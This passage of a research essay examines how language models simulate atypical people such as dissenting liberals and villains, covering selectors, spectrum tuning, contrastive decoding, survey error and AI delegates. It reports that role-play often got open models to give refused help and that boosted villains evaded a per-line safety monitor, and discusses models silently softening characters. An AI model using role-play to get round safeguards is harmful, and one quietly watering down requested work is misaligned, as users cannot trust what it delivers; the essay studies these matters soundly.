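The selector could still reintroduce the suppression. Suppose the base model, playing the hawkish liberal, writes a hawkish reply 80% of the time, and the selector chooses among eight independent candidates. If it picks a dovish candidate whenever there is one, the final reply is hawkish only when all eight candidates are, which happens 0.8⁸ or about 17% of the time. A selector that favors the stated opinion has the opposite effect. Even if the model wrote a hawkish reply only 20% of the time, this selector would have at least one to choose 83% of the time. Both effects get stronger with more candidates.

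The published results are somewhat reassuring, since a selector with strong preferences should have made the replies less varied and less like human ones. But these results are averages over ordinary conversation, so a missing minority opinion might barely affect them. Kang and colleagues say the selector can be told to filter out harmful content or enforce community standards, so they expect that it can change what gets said. To check for unwanted filtering, a researcher could compare how often an opinion appears among the candidates and among the selected replies. This is easy because the candidates can be inspected, whereas a post-trained model working alone leaves no record of what it might have said.

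A selector might also help with people who hold false beliefs. Base models reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people do, and they have trouble simulating someone who doesn't know a fact. Kang and colleagues are exploring a selector that estimates how likely a person is to know a fact and accepts replies that show knowledge of it only that often. For a climate skeptic, the selector would have to estimate which claims the person accepts as well as which they have heard.

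### Training for many kinds of people

Sorensen and colleagues change the post-training itself. In three model families, they found that current methods help models draw on knowledge they already have but make them worse at using examples in the prompt to override their expectations. Liu and colleagues found that preference training raised steerability. These findings could both be true, because training may make a model better at following a description of a person but worse at learning from examples. Liu and colleagues stated the opinion in the prompt, while Sorensen and colleagues often had the model infer it from a person's earlier answers.

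Spectrum tuning uses more than 90 tasks with many acceptable outputs, including predicting the judgments of different individuals. Ordinary instruction training usually pairs a request with one good answer, while spectrum tuning trains the model on several outputs from the same source so that it learns to match their whole range. On held-out data, the tuned models often did better than both the base models and the usual post-trained versions at following the prompt, covering the range of valid answers and matching human distributions.

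For the hawkish liberal, such training should help most when a researcher has some of her earlier answers. There is less reason to expect it to produce a convincing villain, because predicting a person's ratings is a different skill from speaking as that person throughout a scene.

Training on real survey answers is another option. Kim and Lee (2024), cited by Lyman and colleagues, greatly improved predictions of missing answers this way. But retraining is the most expensive of the options Argyle and colleagues list for dealing with interference from post-training, and it can erase other abilities. It can also optimize for the wrong target. In a case Kang and colleagues cite, training a simulator to score well with an automated judge made real people's replies less probable under the model. When Chu and colleagues trained small models specifically to preserve atypical traits, accuracy rose,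 but a gap between typical and atypical people remained.

### Amplifying what a full profile adds

Jun and colleagues alter how the model chooses each word, without changing the model itself. They had found that villains' scores fell most when the immoral parts of the profile concerned motives, such as goals and moral principles, while personality traits such as extraversion made little difference. Their method strengthens the influence of the parts of the profile that the model underplays.

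The model reads two versions of the character's profile, the complete one and a sanitized one without the immoral material. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next word is under each version. Words that the complete profile makes more likely than the sanitized one get a boost:

$$\tilde p(x) \propto p_{\text{full}}(x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{full}}(x)}{p_{\text{clean}}(x)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

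Here $x$ is a possible next word and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the boost. If $\alpha$ is 0, the model writes as usual.

Suppose a neighbor asks a miser for a loan, and the next word is either "no" or "yes". The model gives "no" a probability of 20% with the full profile and 5% with the sanitized one. The full profile makes a refusal four times as likely, but "yes" is still more likely than "no". With $\alpha = 1$, the weight of "no" becomes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and that of "yes" becomes 0.8 × (0.8/0.95) = 0.67, so the probability of "no" rises to 54%. Anything that both profiles encourage equally, such as good grammar or general politeness, cancels out of the ratio.

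Jun and colleagues tried this on two models.

| | Qwen3-8B, default | Qwen3-8B, contrast | Mistral Small, default | Mistral Small, contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity, immoral | 6.39 | 14.38 | 15.78 | 24.38 |
| Character fidelity, moral | 11.39 | 13.91 | 27.12 | 26.22 |
| Flagged lines, immoral | 0.304% | 0.687% | 0.221% | 0.495% |

Fidelity for immoral characters more than doubled with Qwen and rose by about half with Mistral, while fidelity for moral characters fell little or not at all. Storyline quality barely changed. The size of the gain suggests that the models could already represent these motives but gave them too little weight. Even with the gain, Qwen's immoral characters scored slightly below Mistral's without it, so switching from Qwen to Mistral would have achieved as much.

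A judge's bias toward kind characters should have lowered the scores, because the method makes villains less kind. But the judge may give higher scores to villainy that is more obvious than the profile calls for. Human ratings showed the same trend as the automated ones, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The formula has no check for whether a character is already harsh enough, so it could make a mildly selfish person extremely cruel.

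A separate safety model flagged fewer than 0.7% of the immoral characters' lines as unsafe, but that was more than twice the default rate in both models. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that the safety model couldn't detect persuasion that builds over a long conversation, because it judged each line together with the preceding turns. They also note that stronger villains could be misused when a person, rather than another model, steers the scene.

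The method requires access to the model's word probabilities and runs the model twice for every word, so it suits open models better than commercial chatbots. A contrast of this kind might also help with views that are merely unusual. For example, contrasting the full description of the hawkish liberal with the label "liberal" alone would amplify whatever the stated opinion adds. In the earlier example of competing clues, the label alone gave log-odds of −1.5 and the label plus the opinion gave 1.5. Adding the difference of 3 once more would give 4.5, or a success rate of 99%. Real models generate text word by word and don't follow that simple sum closely, so this would need an experiment.

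### Asking for an estimate

A researcher who only wants to know how common a view is can ask the model for percentages, which takes one request instead of a hundred role-played answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave more accurate distributions when they described the answers directly than when they answered as 100 generic personas. This agrees with the results of Grief-Albert and colleagues for larger post-trained models.

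*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) concludes that personas are most reliable for predicting the overall distribution of answers, particularly when a question has few options and most people agree. They do worst at predicting individuals' answers and rare or highly personal answers, which matter most for dissenters.

An estimate of how common a view is can improve a simulation by setting how many of the simulated people hold it. If a model estimates that a fifth of liberals want a larger military, the researcher can write that view into a fifth of the prompts. But the estimate doesn't help the model voice the view, so the difficulties described above remain.

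The estimate also doesn't give the hawkish liberal's own reasons and words. She may trust the Pentagon less than her conservative neighbor does and still want it to have more money, and a figure of 20% can't show that.

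## What is lost when dissenters are simulated badly, and what does restraint protect?

A simulation can misrepresent its dissenters even when its totals look right. The damage can grow when simulated people debate each other or stand in for real people in decisions. But a model that can voice anyone faithfully would also help people who want to run fake accounts or extract dangerous advice, so developers have some reason to limit this ability.

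### A survey that comes out nearly right

Suppose 30% of liberals favor higher military spending, and a researcher simulates 1,000 liberals, stating each person's opinion in the prompt. The table uses the average political scores from the 2024 experiment (75.9% for atypical personas and 92.5% for typical ones), and each failure is treated as expressing the opposite opinion.

| | Speak as hawks | Speak as doves |
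|---|---|---|
| 300 hawks | 228 | 72 |
| 700 doves | 52 | 648 |
| Total | 280 | 720 |

The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, as in the smaller panel described earlier, so the simulated share of hawks is 28%, only 2 points too low. But about a quarter of the hawks argue for the wrong side.

With its scores of 83.5% and 100%, GPT-3.5 Turbo would get about 50 people wrong instead of 124, but its estimate of the share of hawks would be less accurate. All 50 errors turn hawks into doves, with none in the other direction to offset them, so the simulated share falls to 25%.

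If $p$ is the true share of dissenters, $a$ the score for atypical personas and $c$ the score for typical ones, the simulated share is

$$s = pa + (1-p)(1-c)$$

This equals $p$ when $p(1-a) = (1-p)(1-c)$. With the 2024 averages, that happens when about 24% of the group dissents. A true share of 10% would come out as 14%, and a true share of 45% as 38%. A researcher who tested the method on a question with 24% dissent would think it was accurate.

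The errors matter once the researcher asks who the dissenters are. Suppose 40% of the hawks and 10% of the doves are veterans, a difference of 30 points, and the model makes mistakes equally often with veterans and others. In the first simulation, veterans make up 34% of those who speak as hawks and 13% of those who speak as doves, so the difference shrinks to 21 points. With GPT-3.5's scores the difference is 28 points, so GPT-3.5 describes the hawks more accurately even though its total is worse.

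### Limiting what simulations may claim

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) argues that researchers should claim only what the variety among their simulated people can support. One example is a game in which each player tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. People's guesses and GPT-4's both peaked at 33, 50 and 66, but far fewer of GPT-4's fell in between. A researcher could use this simulation to learn which strategies are popular, but not to estimate how many people use each one.

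Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fourteen compared their results with human data. All 14 checked the average, but only nine checked the variation, and most of those nine found less variation than among people. Wu and colleagues also cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that ChatGPT's survey answers were close on average to those in a US election survey but varied much less. Analyses of how opinions depend on personal traits sometimes reached opposite conclusions with the simulated and real data.

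Wu and colleagues recommend reporting variation alongside the average and claiming only broad group patterns when variation is too low. This is good advice, but it wouldn't catch the errors in the survey example. The variance of a yes/no answer, $p(1-p)$, depends only on $p$, the share who say yes. It is 0.21 for the real liberals and 0.20 for the simulated ones. To find the errors, the researcher has to compare each statement with the opinion in its prompt, which is easy when the prompts state the opinions.

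Leaving out dissenters can distort a simulation much more when the simulated people react to one another. Wu and colleagues point to sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold models, in which people act once enough others have. Suppose 100 people at a town meeting oppose a plan. One will speak against it without any support, another after one person has spoken, another after two, and so on up to 99. The first speaker sets off the second, and eventually all 100 speak. If the model gives the first person a typical threshold of 50 instead of 0, nobody speaks, even though the average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 50. Agents that drift toward the model's default view during a debate could cause the same kind of failure, even if they were accurate at the start.

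Some questions depend less on differences between people. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that segregated neighborhoods can form when everyone follows the same simple rule, and Wu and colleagues accept uniform agents for questions like that. But of the nine studies in their review whose questions depended most on differences between people, only four checked both the average and the variation.

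### Delegates that speak for a person

An AI delegate takes part in a group decision on someone's behalf, so its errors affect a particular person. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar et al., 2025) tested delegates in discussions among British participants. In groups of three to five, each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A mediator model drafted a consensus statement, each person criticized it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers then replaced some or all of the critiques with ones written by delegates, each of which had read the original opinion of the person it represented.

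They don't require a delegate to use the person's words. A delegate is a good representative if the group's decision turns out equally good for the participants. Their measure of the shortfall can be written as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[Q(\omega_{\text{people}})\right],\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(\omega_{\text{delegates}})\right]\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the decision procedure, $\omega$ is the outcome it produces, $Q$ scores that outcome for each participant, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the two sets of scores. A perfect delegate has a shortfall of 0. Taking the maximum means the delegate has to do well under every procedure considered.

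Delegates without special training made the final statements significantly worse for the people they replaced. Delegates trained on critiques from 1,332 discussions caused little or no loss. However, another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the statements, so these results don't show whether the participants themselves would have been satisfied.

The experiment also used only one mediator, and Jarrett and colleagues observed that it disregards outlier critiques. This makes the experiment a weak test of how well delegates represent dissenters, because if the mediator ignores an unusual objection, a delegate that drops it gets the same outcome as one that argues for it. A procedure that gave each member a veto would show the difference between those delegates.

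One example shows how a delegate can lose an objection. A participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The smaller trained delegate, with 1 billion parameters, left out the warning and agreed with the draft, writing that it "captures the nuances of the issue well". The larger one, with 30 billion parameters, kept the warning.

Averages can hide such losses too. If a delegate lowers one dissenter's agreement by 20 points and leaves the other four members' agreement unchanged, the average loss is only 4 points. Jarrett and colleagues report average losses, which don't show whether people with unusual opinions lost more than others. They first presented the work in 2023, so newer models may do better. They intend the delegates for simulating decisions and oppose using them to replace accountable people.

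### Predicting what someone would think after reflection

A person can read a delegate's critique and correct it. It is harder to check a prediction of what she would think after a month of reading and argument. Someone might want such a prediction to act on her considered view instead of her first reaction, but no survey records that view. The risk described here rests on argument, because none of the experiments above tested such predictions.

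Suppose the model's prediction mixes the view a person would really reach, $r$, with the model's own default, $d$:

$$\hat r = (1-w)\,r + w\,d$$

Two people would, after reflection, end up at 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale of support for military spending. If the model's default is 4 and $w$ is 0.5, it predicts 3 and 6. The pull toward the default has halved the gap between them, which could be mistaken for reflection bringing people together. A stronger pull would narrow the gap further and look like even greater moral agreement.

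Comparing the predictions with a second model's can sometimes reveal the pull. If the second model's default is 7 and $w$ is the same, it predicts 4.5 and 7.5, each 1.5 points higher than the first model's prediction for the same person. But if developers train their models on similar text and judgments, the models may share a default, and then their agreement is little evidence that the pull is absent.

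Jarrett and colleagues write that the fidelity of a representative is "most solidly grounded in human endorsement". Endorsement is weaker evidence for a prediction of what someone would believe after reflection, because a well-written account of what the hawkish liberal would conclude might persuade her to accept it. But reflection does change people's minds, so a prediction that differs from her current view isn't necessarily wrong.

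### Misrepresentation as a harm in itself

The harms discussed so far have been wrong conclusions or decisions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that misrepresenting a group also harms its members directly. They asked people from 16 US demographic groups open questions, such as what life is like for a woman in American society. They also collected answers from people imitating groups they didn't belong to. They compared both sets of answers, from 3,200 people in all, with those of four models from 2023.

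The models' answers often resembled those of outsiders imitating a group more than those of the group's own members. On the question about life in America, this was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border. This is probably because text that names a group is often written by outsiders. White personas also resembled the imitations more in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the problem extends beyond marginalized groups.

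Simulating marginalized groups badly continues a history of other people speaking for them. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, may advocate medical treatment, while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. A model that learned mainly from the relatives would express their priorities when simulating an autistic person.

That history doesn't apply to liberals who want a larger military, but Liu and colleagues worry about a different harm, that stereotyped simulations could increase polarization. They cite research that links tolerance of other groups to awareness that group memberships overlap. They didn't test whether reading such simulations increases polarization.

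Atypical members of a marginalized group can face both harms. The models often described non-binary people as uniformly troubled when others ignored their pronouns. One real participant, who used both "he" and "they", found the matter more complicated.

A more accurate model would fix the misrepresentation but could worsen the exclusion of people from research about them, since better and cheaper simulations make it more tempting not to ask anyone. Wang and colleagues also object to this exclusion, and say the concern would remain even if models overcame their technical limits. They accept simulations more readily when these supplement human participants, as in a pilot study, or when studying people would be too expensive or would expose them to distressing material.

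### What restraint protects

Liu and colleagues cite two 2023 studies (Deshpande et al. and Wan et al.) which found that models produced significantly more toxic text when researchers assigned them a persona. Those models are now old, and toxic text may be accurate when the persona is a toxic character.

People can also use role-play to get help that a model would otherwise refuse to give, and this usually worked on the open models that Lu and colleagues tested. Working instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous when the model gives them in the voice of a fictional chemist.

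A simulation is usually almost as useful without such instructions. A social scientist who studies violent extremists needs their motives, grievances and reasoning, and rarely needs a usable bomb design. The conflict is greater when the speech itself is dangerous. A convincing recruitment speech could help a researcher understand why people join a violent group, but it could also persuade people to join one.

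The same problem arises with political persuasion. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use more steerable models to spread misinformation or persuade targeted groups. Faithfully simulated dissenters might be especially useful for this, since liberals may trust a liberal who wants a larger military more than a conservative who does. A campaign could invent thousands of these dissenters. The risk is plausible, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure it.

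Softening is a poor defense against such a campaign because the campaigner can rewrite a weak message. A researcher can't fix a softened answer the same way, since rewriting a simulated person's answer is making up data. Refusal is better for the researcher because it is visible. If 72 of the 300 hawks in the survey example had refused to answer, the researcher would know the results were incomplete.

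Removing restraint also wouldn't restore all the missing variety. Wang and colleagues tested four models, including an "uncensored" one whose developers had removed moralizing answers from its training data. Its answers were still less varied than people's.

### What developers want models to voice

Published rules show which limits developers intend. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its general-access models to behave, distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know aren't the speaker's own view. Playing a role or writing a persuasive essay on request therefore doesn't violate Claude's honesty rules. The rules on avoiding harm still apply.

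The document warns against both overcaution and overcompliance. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to refuse clearly hypothetical scenarios or fiction, add needless caveats, or water down its help without telling the user. It also doesn't want Claude to play a controversial figure in a way that could be hurtful and embarrass the company, and it notes that some people use creative work as a pretext for harmful requests. Claude may therefore sometimes decline to play a bigot, but it should tell the user when it won't do part of a task, including when it makes the character milder than requested.

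These are intentions, and Anthropic says that Claude's behavior may not always match them. They also don't cover every failure. For example, no rule requires a model to portray a hawkish liberal as a dove, so a model that does this is making a mistake rather than following a rule.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, as the company's formal framework for model behavior. Under it, models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI justifies this by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

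The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists the spec's rules. One is that models should present perspectives from any point on an opinion spectrum, which would cover the hawkish liberal. Others forbid targeted political manipulation, hateful content directed at protected groups, and contributions to violent extremist agendas. These rules can conflict. A faithful simulation of a prejudiced survey respondent may be hateful, and the same political speech can be research material or manipulation, depending on what the user does with it.

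Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against those rules. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models tended to do better at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgmental refusals.

Anthropic also tests whether models treat political sides equally. Anthropic calls its method Paired Prompts, and it resembles the mirrored prompts described earlier. eWeek's *Anthropic* gives the example of arguing that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it. Fortune (2025) reported these scores for even-handedness:

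| Model | Score, % |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 |
| Grok 4 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 |
| GPT-5 | 89 |
| Llama 4 | 66 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts as a check, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Such a response is close to softening, so the choice of grader affects whether the test detects it. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias.

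The test also covers opposing sides rather than individuals, so a model could argue perfectly for both parties and still fail to voice a liberal who agrees with conservatives on defense. eWeek describes a more suitable goal, in which Claude passes an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing political views so accurately that the people who hold them agree with the description. For atypical people, the judges would have to share the same mixture of views, because a panel of ordinary liberals might well reject an accurate portrait of a liberal who is conservative on defense.

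### Who should have access?

The case for open access is that novelists, small charities and ordinary citizens also need to understand people they disagree with. Liu and colleagues add that aligning models to particular values may make them less useful to a global audience. But once a developer releases a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and the people deceived by fake voices had no say in the release. These objections are weaker when the ability is already public. Anyone can download a base model, and base models voice stated dislikes more reliably than assistants do.

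Developers could instead give vetted researchers a separate, more faithful model. Anthropic already has some specialized models that its constitution doesn't fully fit, though it doesn't mention simulating people as one of their uses. Vetting would let someone review each study's purpose and record how researchers use the model. It would also let the gatekeeper decide which dissenters researchers can study. A developer might approve a project on vaccine refusal and reject one on opposition to AI companies. An independent review board would reduce that problem, but outsiders still couldn't repeat the work.

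Wang and colleagues' argument suggests asking people directly whenever their identity matters to the question, which protects their right to speak for themselves. However, as the researchers note, companies already sell simulated participants. If better simulators are unavailable, those companies may keep using worse ones instead of recruiting people.

Wu and colleagues would limit what researchers claim rather than restrict access. Journals could enforce this limit by requiring authors to compare simulations with human data. But a company that tests advertisements on simulated voters doesn't have to publish anything, and a limit on scientific claims doesn't protect the public from persuasion.

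Much of this disagreement concerns dangerous instructions, hateful speech and mass persuasion, so it gives little reason to tolerate errors in simulating people who are merely unusual. If a survey simulation specifies that a liberal wants a larger military and the model answers as if she opposed one, the error protects nobody. Developers could correct it without loosening their rules on weapons or extremist recruitment.
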